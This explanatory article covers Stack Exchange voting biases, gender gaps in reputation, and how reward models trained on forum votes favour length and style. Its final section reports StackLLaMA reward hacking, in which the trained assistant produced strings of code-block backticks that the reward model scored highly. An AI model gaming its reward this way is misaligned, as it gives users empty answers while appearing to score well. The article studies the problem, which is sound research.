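| Asker accepts an answer | +15 for its author, +2 for the asker |
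| Site accepts a suggested edit | +2 for the editor, up to 1,000 in total |
| Answer wins a bounty | Its author gains the points that the other user gave up |
| Answer marked as spam | −100 for the author |

*Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (May, Wachs and Hannak, 2018) lists the same values, except that an upvote on a question was worth 5 points then. It is now worth 10, according to *Vote up*, a help page for Server Fault, the network's site for system administrators.

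One upvote offsets five downvotes. An answer with 3 upvotes and 9 downvotes has a score of −6, yet its author has gained 12 points. An author gains points overall whenever more than one vote in six is an upvote, so posting many mediocre answers can raise a person's reputation. Stack Exchange's *How does reputation work?* describes reputation as partly reflecting expertise and peers' respect, but it also reflects how much a person writes.

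The points for an upvote don't depend on how hard the question was. If a programmer spends an afternoon tracking down a rare bug, and the asker accepts the answer and two people upvote it, the programmer earns 35 points. A ten-minute answer about how to reverse a list might earn 3,000 points from 300 upvotes over the years. If all 300 arrived on one day, the daily cap would limit the author to 200 points. The cap therefore takes few points from people who answer common questions that readers keep looking up, and more from people whose answers are briefly popular.

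An upvote on a question originally earned 10 reputation points, but Stack Overflow cut this to 5 in 2010 (*Important reputation rule changes*). According to May and colleagues, the company argued that answers are worth more than questions and that askers already benefit from the answers they get. It also wanted to discourage a few users who had built large reputations by asking hundreds of questions. May and colleagues objected that there would be no answers without questions, and the company has since restored the 10 points.

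Users also earn badges, which on Server Fault include ones for casting a first upvote, voting 30 times in a day, and casting all 40 votes allowed in a day, ten of which are only for questions. The daily limit restrains heavy voters somewhat, but the badge for reaching it gives people a reason to vote on posts they would otherwise have skipped. May and colleagues cite earlier research showing that badges influence what users do, but they don't give the size of the effect.

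### Does it pay to answer first?

A 2013 study that May and colleagues cite found that answering quickly, ideally first, was among the best ways to build a reputation. Choosing subjects with few experts and answering at off-peak hours also helped.

In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analyzed about 23 million votes in 250 Stack Exchange communities from 2009 to 2014. The median wait was 2.8 hours for a first answer and 4.5 hours for the answer the asker eventually accepted. About 10% of questions got no answer, and 42% got only one, whose writer had no competition. A preference pair needs two answers, so fewer than half of the questions could supply one.

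Early answers may do well because of who writes them. Burghardt and colleagues describe a 2012 study of Stack Overflow that found that early answers tend to come from users with higher reputations, and that askers tend to like the first answer more. The longer a question went without an answer, the less likely the asker was to ever accept one. In their own analysis, the order in which answers arrived had little effect on votes once they accounted for other features, such as an answer's position on the page. An early answer still has more time to collect votes, so answering quickly can earn points even if voters don't care about speed.

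### More answers, less reading

Burghardt and colleagues studied what voters rely on when they face many answers. For questions with 2 to 20 answers, they used features of each answer to predict whether it would get the next vote. The features included the answer's position on the page, score, readability, number of links, author's reputation and word share (its share of all the words in the thread's answers). They scaled every feature from 0 to 1 so they could compare the effects.

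Position and word share mattered most, and both mattered more as the number of answers grew. Readability, links and the author's reputation mattered little. The researchers suggest that people facing a long page stop comparing answers carefully and pick one that is near the top or takes up a lot of the screen. They also suggest that people who vote late, when there are many answers, may have been less careful to begin with.

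Word share measures an answer's length relative to the other answers to the same question. A 300-word answer has 75% of the words beside a single 100-word answer, but only 25% beside three others of its own length. When the analysis included both word share and raw word count, the effect of raw word count was slightly negative. Voters seem to favor answers that are long compared with the others, rather than long answers in general.

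There are two reasons to be careful with this result. A relatively long answer may be more complete, and the records don't include a separate measure of quality. The growing effect of word share could come partly from the scale. The researchers ranked each answer's word share against those of all answers on the network, including answers with only one rival. In a thread with ten answers, most shares are small and fall close together on that scale, so the same preference for longer answers would produce a larger estimate. Position doesn't have this problem because they scaled it by the number of answers in the thread.

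### A rule change that moved answers

Stack Exchange lists answers by score, so answers near the top might get more votes because they are better rather than because of their position. In August 2009, Stack Overflow switched from listing answers with the same score oldest first to listing them in random order, which helps to separate the effects of position and quality.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman compared about 200,000 votes from before the change with 2.8 million from after it. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when the site always listed it first than when the order was random.

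With 15 answers on the page, for example, voters chose the older of two tied answers about 45% of the time under the old rule and 35% under the new one. The new rule ordered tied answers randomly, so the older one came first only half the time, and the researchers infer that voters chose it about 25% of the time when it came second. If so, moving up one place would nearly double its chance of being chosen. An earlier study of the same change found no significant effect, apparently because it pooled questions with few answers and questions with many.

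The same team also paid 498 people to choose the most correct answer to each of ten questions from the network's site for English learners. Everyone saw two or eight answers in random order, but some also saw invented scores, with the highest at the top. Those who saw scores chose an answer from the top half of the page 58% of the time when there were two answers and 68% when there were eight. Without scores, people still favored the top half of eight answers, but they preferred the second of two, a preference the researchers couldn't explain.

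Once the researchers accounted for position, the size of the invented score made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the 2013 experiment in which a false upvote attracted more upvotes even though it couldn't move a comment up the page, but the tasks were different. Visitors to that news site could react to one comment at a time, while these participants had to pick one answer from several. The invented scores also determined the order of the answers, so this experiment couldn't fully separate the effect of score from the effect of position. Together with the test on Stack Overflow questions that found no herding, the result suggests that an answer's position on Stack Exchange matters more than its score.

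When a question had two answers, votes on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites followed nearly the same pattern as the paid participants' choices. The participants saw the answers in an arbitrary order, so position could explain much of the voting. With eight answers, real voters favored the top one more strongly than the participants did, so its quality may have mattered too.

A reward model has access to an answer's length but not its position, which is one reason to test whether models trained on these votes favor long answers.

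### What askers accept

The asker alone chooses which answer to accept, and Burghardt's team found only a weak correlation between acceptance and score, between 0.1 and 0.2. Stack Overflow gives a badge to the author of a question's top-scoring answer if that answer has more than twice the score of an accepted answer with over 10 points. Stack Overflow reports that 21 people earned the badge in February 2026.

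Askers relied on position and word share even more than voters did. Voting required 15 reputation points, while an asker could be new to both the site and the subject. The researchers therefore suggest that high scores may be a better sign of quality than acceptance by the asker, which earlier studies often used.

But askers also influence voters. In the 250 communities, people were more likely to vote for an answer after the asker accepted it than before, and the difference grew with the number of answers. The answer's text usually hadn't changed, so the acceptance itself probably attracted votes. On Server Fault, an accepted answer also moves to the top of the page unless the asker wrote it. So a beginner's choice can affect the scores of everyone who answered.

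Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, found that askers accepted the longest answer in 63% of 24,496 questions posted since 2017. Accepted answers averaged 1,160 characters and the others 754.

These questions had about 2.2 answers each, so an asker choosing at random would have picked the longest 46% to 50% of the time. The preference for the longest answer is real but moderate, and it may also reflect timing. The researchers didn't know when askers made their choice, so they counted only answers posted up to the time of the accepted one. This made the accepted answer the latest of those counted, and its author could have read the others and added what they had missed. The results were similar when the researchers included answers posted up to a day later.

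The accepted answer came from the answerer with the highest reputation in 56% of cases, which is closer to chance. Amendola and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found voters favor well-known users regardless of quality, but Burghardt's team found that an answerer's reputation hardly mattered. Any effect of reputation is probably smaller than the effect of length.

### Who collects the points

Two studies compared men and women on Stack Overflow, using software that guesses gender from usernames and locations. May and colleagues studied 10,571 men and the same number of women, all with at least 100 points. Amendola and colleagues studied 418,157 people who had answered questions since 2017, about 11% of them women. The table gives averages per person.

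| | Women, 2018 study | Men, 2018 study | Women, 2026 study | Men, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 942 | 1,703 | 973 | 1,529 |
| Answers written | 19.5 | 39.8 | 20.2 | 29.6 |
| Questions asked | 16.4 | 13.5 | not given | not given |
| Upvotes cast | 115 | 170 | 110 | 145 |
| Average score of an answer | not given | not given | 1.69 | 2.04 |

In the 2018 study, women had 55% of men's reputation on average. The difference in the number of answers accounted for about three quarters of the gap, and men's older accounts accounted for another 22%. After allowing for all the measured differences, 11% of the gap remained, which could come from discrimination or from something the study didn't measure, such as the quality of the answers.

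May and colleagues then recalculated everyone's reputation with question upvotes worth 10 points instead of 5. Women's average rose to 71% of men's, and the median woman's reputation rose from 73% of the median man's to 116%. Men's average stayed higher because most users with very large totals were men. The recalculation left everyone's posts unchanged, although a higher reward might lead people to ask more questions.

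Stack Overflow now uses the rule simulated in the earlier study. Women had 64% of men's reputation on average in the 2026 study, compared with 55% in the earlier one, but the two studies sampled different users, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the rule.

Amendola and colleagues also checked whether women's answers were worse. They took questions that both a man and a woman had answered, removed the names, and had five language models pick the best answer. When a model's pick differed from the asker's, it chose a man's answer over a woman's accepted one about as often as the reverse, with the two rates never more than 1.7 percentage points apart. The researchers conclude that men have more points because they post more, not because they write better answers.

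That conclusion is more convincing for acceptance than for votes. The models were small, and the best matched the choices of paid human judges 76% of the time. More importantly, women's answers scored 17% lower on average than men's, and writing fewer answers can't by itself explain a lower average. Women may have answered questions with fewer readers, or their answers may have had less time to collect votes. Voters may also have favored men, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

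Their data also give a rare estimate of who casts the votes. Women made up 11% of this group but cast only about 9% of its upvotes, so counting users would slightly exaggerate women's influence on the labels.

Using reputation to identify experts can repeat the gender imbalance. *Understanding and Addressing Gender Bias in Expert Finding Task* (Amendola, Passarella and colleagues, 2024) tested systems that choose which users should answer a new question. Systems that relied on reputation or activity favored men, because men post more. Giving extra weight to answers by high-reputation users would risk the same result.

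### A drier style than Reddit's

Stack Exchange's rules favor impersonal, well-organized answers over the anecdotes and slang that do well on Reddit. According to Burghardt and colleagues, its sites remove posts that are too subjective or argumentative, or that are likely to start a discussion rather than produce answers. Greetings, thanks and jokes are also unwelcome. On a programming site, the ideal answer usually contains code that a stranger can copy years later.

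A small group also writes most of the answers. In May and colleagues' sample, the 10% of users with the highest reputations wrote 68% of the answers but asked only 28% of the questions. Newcomers therefore learn what an answer should look like mainly from people who have already succeeded under the points system.

None of these studies measured humor, greetings or formatting, so they don't show that voters dislike jokes. If the rules keep most chatty answers off the page, the data contain few cases where voters ranked a joke below another answer, as with data from strictly moderated subreddits.

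Style also varies within the network. On its site for programming puzzles and "code golf", people compete to solve a problem with the shortest program. Questions there had about 8 answers on average, compared with fewer than 3 across the network. A dataset without limits on pairs would therefore contain many more pairs per question from this site than from a typical one.

Stack Overflow used to close questions that had no single right answer, but it has recently loosened its rules. In November 2025, it said that some of the most valuable discussions involve preferences and personal experience. The first version of its test of such questions replaced the usual votes with thumbs up and down and removed reputation and accepted answers. Stack Overflow opened the test to all users on February 19, 2026. Votes on these answers may come to resemble Reddit's, because people can reward an experience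 they share or an opinion they agree with.

The company has also reduced what users need reputation for. Stack Overflow's *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) says the old thresholds once helped stop spam but now keep newcomers from contributing. Besides introducing the free votes for new users, the company dropped the 20-point requirement for joining public chat rooms. To prevent abuse, it said it would withdraw free votes from people with suspicious voting patterns and reverse the votes they had cast.

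Newcomers' free votes will affect few new questions, since Stack Overflow received only 969 in September 2026, according to *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026). But the site also has about 36 million answers. If newcomers use their free votes on those, the scores will gradually also reflect the tastes of people whom the original rules kept from voting.

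## Tests of reward models trained on votes

If Stack Exchange voters favor long answers, a reward model trained on their votes may learn to favor length itself, or it may learn what made the better long answers good. Researchers can find out which by testing the model. Some tests measure how well it predicts votes left out of its training, which shows how well it has learned one crowd's choices. Others measure how well those choices match somebody else's, using benchmarks of paired answers whose labels come from an answer key, paid annotators or a different crowd.

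### Votes as practice data

In 2021, Anthropic researchers trained a model on pairs ranked by votes from public forums such as Stack Exchange, then trained it further on a small set of human comparisons. They called the first stage preference model pretraining. Votes are cheaper to collect than human comparisons. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results, saying that pretraining let a model learn more from a few comparisons and helped with several different sets of them. But Anthropic had only about 5,000 human comparisons, and it tested its models on the same kind of data they had trained on.

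Meta later included pairs from Stack Exchange and SHP in the training data for the reward models behind Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models.

Stanford released two reward models called SteamSHP, trained on SHP and the helpfulness data from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The larger one, with 3 billion parameters, picked the higher-scored answer 72.8% of the time. The smaller one, with 780 million, did so 72.0% of the time, so almost quadrupling the model's size raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

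A model trained on SHP alone should reach 72% to 73% accuracy overall, and between 65% and 80% in individual subreddits, according to Stanford. These figures exclude pairs longer than the 512 tokens (a few hundred words) the model could read at a time, so they are weak evidence about the longest answers. A model trained on one subreddit predicts votes poorly in an unrelated one, such as r/askcarguys after training on r/askculinary, though Stanford gives no figure for this.

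Training on fewer pairs sometimes made reward models more accurate. For r/askculinary, Stanford researchers kept only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, and no more than five pairs per post. The resulting model was more accurate on new pairs with score ratios below 3.5, including those below 2, which had been excluded from its training data. Luck probably decides many close votes, so excluding them may do little harm.

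### The same model trained on three forums

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, made the most direct comparison of forums. They collected 800,000 preference pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on each set. Each pair consisted of two randomly chosen answers with different net votes. They describe no timing rule like SHP's, so an answer could win because it was posted earlier. On Stack Exchange, they counted the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote.

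The table shows the percentage of benchmark pairs that each model got right. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Benchmark | Source of its labels | Quora | Reddit | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | Votes on the chatbot comparison site LMArena | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| PPE, objective | Answer keys for math, code, science and other tasks | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 |
| RMB | GPT-4, with human checks | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 |
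| RewardBench | Mixed; covers chat, reasoning and safety | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 |
| RM-Bench | Mixed; includes answers with planted errors | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 |

The reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes beat those trained on the other two forums on every benchmark, and the Reddit model did little better than guessing at LMArena votes. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to higher-quality data. Similarity to the benchmark answers, which are mostly by AI models, could also contribute. A carefully organized Stack Exchange answer looks more like an AI model's answer than a two-line Reddit comment does.

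The difference between the Reddit and Quora models is harder to explain by quality alone. The model trained on Reddit votes did better on RewardBench and on questions with known answers, but about 5 points worse at predicting LMArena votes and almost 7 points worse on RMB. If Reddit's votes were simply noisier, its model should have done worse on every test. Reddit's voters may therefore reward something that LMArena's voters and GPT-4 don't. That probably isn't an informal tone, since Movva and colleagues found that voters on both Reddit and LMArena like informality. A different choice of subreddits might also change the result.

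Wang and colleagues then tried to clean the data by dropping every pair in which an existing reward model scored the answer with fewer votes higher. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4, but raised the Stack Exchange model's only from 84.4 to 84.9. Stack Exchange's votes apparently needed less cleaning, perhaps because of the site's stricter moderation. The published comparison doesn't include Reddit.

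The researchers also trained models on only the Stack Exchange pairs that the filter had rejected. These models chose the wrong RewardBench answer so often that reversing their choices would have scored 80% to 84%. The researchers conclude that the rejected votes reflect genuine preferences that are opposite to RewardBench's.

However, the experiment can't distinguish an unusual taste from chance, because the filter would produce this result even if the votes were random. If voters decided every pair by flipping a coin, about half of their choices would contradict the filtering model. If researchers kept only those pairs, every label would be the opposite of the filtering model's choice, and a new model trained on them would learn to choose the opposite too.

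### Why math votes transfer and cooking votes don't

A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site did almost as well as one trained on the whole network. It scored 62.9% on LMArena votes and 83.3% on RewardBench. Models trained only on Stack Overflow, or only on the many smaller sites, scored similarly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the preferences of people in one forum community don't depend much on the subject.

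The two teams tested different things, so this result need not contradict Stanford's warning about cooking and cars. Stanford tested whether a model could predict votes in another subreddit, where local customs and inside jokes affect what gets upvoted. The benchmarks mostly reward traits that any audience might want, such as being correct, complete and on topic. A model could learn those traits from math votes and still be bad at predicting what car enthusiasts upvote. The math site also shares its reputation system, page layout and many of its rules with the rest of Stack Exchange, while subreddits have less in common.

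The two teams also disagree about close votes. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs whose scores differed by 1 to 2 points, 3 to 5, 6 to 10, and 11 or more. The model trained on the closest pairs scored lowest on RewardBench (79.9%, against 85.2% for the model trained on the widest gaps) but highest on RM-Bench (75.2% against 71.1%). On LMArena votes, all four models scored between 62.3% and 63.1%.

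The tests differ again. Luck in close votes makes individual labels less reliable, but it may not favor one kind of answer over another, so a model with enough pairs can still learn from those labels. Stanford's model for r/askculinary had fewer than 50,000 training pairs, so it may have needed pairs with more reliable labels.

### From a shortcut to a smaller preference for length

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange alone and trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They held back some pairs for testing and sorted them by whether the preferred answer was longer.

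Early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. To see what this means, suppose that the longer answer wins 60% of all pairs, an invented figure. The model would then choose the longer answer in

0.60 × 82% + 0.40 × 43% = 66%

of pairs, because it also chose the longer answer in the 43% of cases where it was wrong about a shorter winner. So the model would favor length more than the voters themselves. With these accuracies, that would be true whenever longer answers win fewer than about 70% of pairs.

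Wang and colleagues measured this with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, in this case whether an answer is the longer of the two and whether it is preferred. If each answer is equally likely to be listed first, phi is twice the share of pairs in which the longer answer is preferred, minus 1. In the example, phi is 0.20 for the voters and 0.33 for the model.

In the actual data, the models' choices consistently tracked length more closely than the voters' choices did. The same was true of formatting, such as lists and headings, though length mattered more. These gaps tended to shrink with more training data and larger models. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by roughly the same amount on pairs where the shorter response won, while accuracy stayed about the same on pairs where the longer one won.

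The next table continues the example. Only the accuracies in the first row come from the study.

| Correct when the longer answer won | Correct when the shorter answer won | How often the model picks the longer answer | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 57% | 66% | 0.33 |
| 82% | 70% | 61% | 0.22 |
| 82% | 82% | 56% | 0.13 |
| The voters | | 60% | 0.20 |

An undertrained model seems to use length as a shortcut because counting words is easier than judging content. As it learns more about content, it relies on length less. A model that was equally accurate on both kinds of pairs would favor length less than the voters do, but no model in the study reached equal accuracy.

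The change also affected which answers the models selected. Wang and colleagues had a small assistant write 256 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best one. The picks became shorter on average as training continued, and the 72-billion-parameter model picked shorter answers than the 7-billion one. Training on more votes therefore weakened the reward model's preference for long answers, even though the voters like them.

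### Why scores on matters of opinion did not improve

With more training data, models of every size became steadily better at rejecting answers that contained planted errors, missed the point or left something out. On questions with known answers, the smallest model didn't improve, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests but got worse on harder ones, and the largest model improved on all of them.

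Agreement with other people's opinions didn't improve at any size. The researchers tested this with LMArena votes, GPT-4's judgments, and HelpSteer2, which contains ratings by trained annotators who followed written guidelines. The models' errors on these tests soon stopped falling, and on some tests began to rise.

Wang and colleagues suspect that a difference in taste is partly responsible. If LMArena's voters like long answers with many headings, a reward model that stops rewarding length will match their votes less often, even if it has become better at scoring content. To check this, they fitted a formula that predicts each benchmark label from the difference in the model's scores and the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. This gives every model the same chance to benefit from the voters' taste in style, so the remaining differences between models should come mostly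 from content.

The correction changed the results for LMArena and GPT-4 considerably, and more so for larger models and longer training. With the correction, the largest model outperformed the 7-billion-parameter one on LMArena votes. The correction barely changed the results for HelpSteer2, perhaps because its annotators had stricter instructions.

Two benchmarks that use AI judges show how much the judges' instructions matter. Arena Hard's instructions include helpfulness, relevance and concision as criteria. By those criteria, the answers that the reward models picked kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. AlpacaEval's only criterion is which answer is best from a human perspective, and its scores rose and fell with answer length. On AlpacaEval, the largest model's picks were best after 600,000 pairs. A developer who used only AlpacaEval might have stopped training more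 than 9 million pairs earlier than one who used Arena Hard. Whether that would be too early depends on whether users want brief answers.

Even after the correction for style, more training data didn't improve the models' agreement with opinions. Wang and colleagues don't settle on a reason, but they suggest that the models may also differ from the benchmarks on emotion, culture or other things that nobody measured.

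Some benchmark labels are also mistaken. One LMArena user asked for a proof or disproof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The voter preferred an answer that "proved" the claim. The other answer gave a correct counterexample, in which 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The vote-trained model scored the correct answer 0.76 and the false proof −1.84, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 93% chance that the correct answer wins. The benchmark counts the model's preference for the correct answer as an error. The researchers chose this case, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

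### Votes first, paid annotators second

Developers rarely have to choose between votes and paid labels, since they can train a model on votes first and then on paid labels, as Anthropic did. Wang and colleagues tested this approach with the 15-million-pair models. They trained some models directly on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons and others on votes before those comparisons.

| 7-billion model, accuracy at rejecting polished but wrong answers | HelpSteer2 only | Votes, then HelpSteer2 |
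|---|---|---|
| Without correcting for style | 63.8% | 82.4% |
| After correcting for style | 78.9% | 86.6% |

The correction adds 15 points for the model that wasn't trained on votes but only 4 for the one that was. Training on votes therefore seems to have made the final model less prone to errors caused by length and formatting, at least on this test. The benefit was smaller with more paid comparisons. With about 800,000 of them, training on votes raised accuracy after the correction only from 83.4% to 85.7%.

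Vote data can therefore reduce one bias that a small set of careful labels leaves in place. The experiment doesn't show what happens to voters' other tastes, such as Stack Exchange voters' dislike of greetings. Paid comparisons might remove these tastes, but the dislike of greetings might remain if few of the comparisons include one.

### Which preferences people can write down

A developer could also replace votes with written criteria, such as "the explanation skips no steps", and have a language model check them. If criteria predicted votes as well as a trained reward model did, developers could read them and cross out any they disagreed with. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested how far this works. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and three kinds of judgment:

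- community votes, such as upvotes on jokes or citations of research papers
- gatekeepers' verdicts, such as whether a conference accepts a paper
- expert picks from a larger pool, such as prizes

For each task, the researchers used several automated methods to search for criteria that predict the outcome. A language model scored every text on these criteria, and a second model predicted the outcome from the scores. The researchers compared the second model with a full model that could also learn directly from the texts. The gap between the two is the part of the preference that the criteria miss.

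On the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the median gap was 0.047 for votes, 0.044 for verdicts and 0.022 for expert picks, so the criteria came closest to matching the experts' picks. Experts who award a prize often have to justify their choice, which may lead them to rely on reasons they can state. Their picks were also the hardest for any model to predict, which leaves less room for a gap. But when the researchers measured the gap as a share of what the full model could predict, the criteria still explained votes least well.

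The gap also tended to grow with the number of people involved in a judgment. Spangher and colleagues relate this to the idea that groups develop shared tastes that nobody has put into words, but say they haven't proved it. The number of judges explains only a little of the variation between tasks.

Results for Reddit and Stack Exchange vary widely. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the improvement over guessing that criteria alone achieve, as a share of the full model's improvement.

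| Task | Written criteria | Full model | Share from criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Jokes, upvotes | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| r/WritingPrompts, upvotes on stories | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Stack Overflow, answer votes | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
| Stack Overflow, accepted answer | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Stack Overflow, bounty winner | 0.787 | 0.811 | 92% |
| Math site, answer votes | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
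| Math site, bounty winner | 0.714 | 0.738 | 90% |

On Stack Overflow, the study's criteria account for votes about as well as for bounty awards, which it treats as expert picks. But anyone with enough reputation can offer a bounty, often because they don't know the answer, so the awards don't necessarily reflect expert judgment.

### What the votes on jokes reward

Written criteria achieved 85% of the full model's improvement in r/Jokes, even though humor seems like the taste least likely to fit into written rules. Spangher and colleagues grouped jokes by length, format and topic, then compared the top quarter of scores in each group with the bottom quarter, so longer jokes couldn't rank higher merely for being longer. Leaving out the middle half makes the comparison easier than ordinary prediction. The criteria were tested only on jokes of at least 200 characters, so one-liners are mostly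 missing. The jokes are also posts in a forum people visit to laugh, rather than comments under someone's question.

The two strongest criteria were how shareable a joke is and whether it misleads the reader before revealing the truth. Misdirection describes how a joke works, but shareability is closer to a prediction that people will like it, so a high shareability score explains little about why they do.

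The full model also relied on signs that a joke was an old favorite, such as a pun most readers would already know. The version trained only on the text scored 0.747, which fell to 0.641 after the researchers subtracted what they could predict from 58 such side cues. The 0.641 is a low estimate because the subtraction also removes any real quality that correlates with the cues.

Taste in jokes also changed over time. When the researchers trained the text model only on jokes from 2018 or earlier, its advantage over the written criteria on jokes from 2019 and 2020 fell from 0.060 to 0.007. The criteria predicted the later jokes about as well as before, so nearly everything the model had learned beyond them had gone out of date within two years. If the same is true of jokes in answers, a reward model trained on SHP's pre-2023 posts may reward humor that readers are now tired of.

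Moderators' removals in r/Jokes appeared even easier to predict from criteria, which scored 0.904 against the full model's 0.923. One might expect this, since moderators enforce posted rules. But Spangher and colleagues call the result unstable because leaving out one of the 55 time periods can change the criteria's score by 0.187.

In r/WritingPrompts, where people write stories from prompts, the time and order of posting predicted upvotes better than the text did (0.829 against 0.792). Much of a story's score could therefore come from being posted early. The text model still beat the criteria among stories at similar positions in the posting order, although its advantage was about 30% smaller.

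### Does more data remove audience effects?

*WorldPM* presents an optimistic view of vote data. In this view, each vote may be biased or careless, but the errors differ, so a model trained on millions of votes from many kinds of people will learn what they have in common. The results on planted errors and length support this, as does the finding that close votes train a model about as well as lopsided ones.

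However, voters can also share an audience effect. Suppose jokes beat equally helpful plain answers 60% of the time in every community. A thousand pairs would measure that percentage to within about 3 points, and 15 million to within about 0.03. Either way, the reward model would give jokes a bonus of about 0.4, and more data would only make that bonus more precise. If jokes instead won 60% of the time in half of the communities and 40% in the other half, with equally many pairs from each half, the bonus would average out to zero.

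Whether averaging works therefore depends on which tastes communities share. Political preferences should partly cancel out if the data include forums on both sides. A fondness for humor probably won't, since Goyal, Lambert and colleagues found funny comments among the top-scoring ones in almost every subreddit. The 15-million-pair dataset is also less diverse than you might expect from its size. Its questions range from physics to freelancing, but all the voters used one network with the same reputation system.

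The findings on length fit both views. Most of what the extra data removed was the models' exaggeration of the voters' preference for length. Even afterward, the models favored length at least as much as the voters did.

A reward model isn't given posting times, but the text it trains on can reveal them. In about 4% to 5% of answers on the math site, the writer mentions adding to earlier answers, which marks the answer as late. On Reddit, people whose posts do well sometimes add "EDIT: thanks for the gold", and a model could learn to reward the thanks. Spangher and colleagues deleted such notes before training. SHP's published filters exclude edited posts but don't mention edited comments.

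### What accuracy cannot show about taste

The RLHF Book calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Developers who want an assistant that gives good answers use a reward model as a proxy for good judgment, then use agreement with a benchmark's labels as a proxy for the reward model's quality.

Two reward models with the same accuracy can reward very different answers. For example, two models could each get 800 out of 1,000 pairs right, scoring 80% on the benchmark. One model's 200 mistakes might be spread across unrelated kinds of answers, while the other's might all come from scoring a joke above sound advice. An assistant trained with the second model would probably joke much more.

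A low score is just as ambiguous. The reward model trained on Reddit votes scored 55.1% on LMArena votes, which could mean that Reddit voters are poor judges or that they want different things from an answer. LMArena votes also reflect the taste of a particular audience, and nobody has shown that this taste is closer than Reddit's to what a person with a rash or a legal problem needs.

The benchmarks also mainly test correctness, relevance, reasoning and safety. None of the categories that Wang and colleagues report concerns humor, personal stories or political agreement, the tastes other studies have found in Reddit's votes. A reward model could give a large bonus for a story about a family bakery without lowering its score in any of these categories.

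The three models trained on Quora, Reddit and Stack Exchange would allow a better test, because they started from the same model and learned from the same number of pairs. Researchers could write several versions of one answer with the same facts, adding a joke to one, a personal story to another and a political remark to a third, and score each version with all three models. They would also need a version with a neutral sentence of the same length, to control for the effect of a longer answer. If the joke raised the Reddit model's score and lowered the Stack Exchange model's, the difference would have to come from the forums' data.

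## Experiments with assistants trained on votes

If a reward model slightly favors anecdotes, whether people see more of them depends on how developers use the model to train an assistant. In theory, that training can make an assistant use anecdotes very often even though voters only slightly prefer them.

### How training magnifies a preference

An assistant trained on reward alone could drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the assistant as it was before this training. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

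average reward − b × drift

Drift is zero while the assistant gives every answer the same probability as the starting model does, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. (Its technical name is KL divergence.) The number b sets the strength of the penalty. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give the exact solution, which is also the basis of the DPO method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Rearranged, it is:

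new probability = old probability × exp(reward / b) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every answer to a question. It therefore cancels when we compare two kinds of answer:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / b)

On Reddit, answers that offered anecdotes or encouragement in place of guidance won 55% of their comparisons, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. With b = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that style by exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4. If the starting model used the style in 10% of answers, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 7.4 to 9, so the trained assistant uses it in about 45% of answers. Jokes on Reddit won 51.5% of the time, so their reward gap is 0.06, and a model that started with jokes in 10% of answers would end with them in about 17%.

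A weaker penalty magnifies the preference more. Both styles in this table start at 10% of answers.

| Penalty strength b | Style that wins 55% | Style that wins 51.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.12 | 37% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 17% |
| 0.04 | 94% | 33% |

At b = 1, training multiplies the old odds by the voters' odds, 55 to 45. At b = 0.1, it multiplies them by the tenth power of the voters' odds. Unpopular styles shrink just as fast, so at b = 0.1 a style that wins 45% of the time would fall from 10% of answers to 1.5%.

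These figures assume that answers in the two styles are otherwise equally good and that training continues until it reaches the best possible trade-off. Developers often stop earlier. Some rescale the rewards to keep training stable, which changes what a given b means. The formula multiplies habits the starting model already has, so a model that never jokes would not start joking. The formula also assumes that the reward model, which learned from human comments, gives the same bonus to a machine's anecdote as to a person's.

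### Empty code blocks and longer answers

In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, trained a demonstration model called StackLLaMA on Stack Exchange data. The company first trained Meta's LLaMA model to imitate text from the network. It then built a reward model from the votes, using at most ten pairs of answers per question, and trained the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

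*StackLlama*, the company's guide to the project, describes occasional sudden jumps in reward. When the developers looked at the answers, they found mostly repetitions of the three backticks that mark a block of code. Stack Exchange answers containing code usually rank higher, and the reward model had learned to give the backticks themselves a high score.

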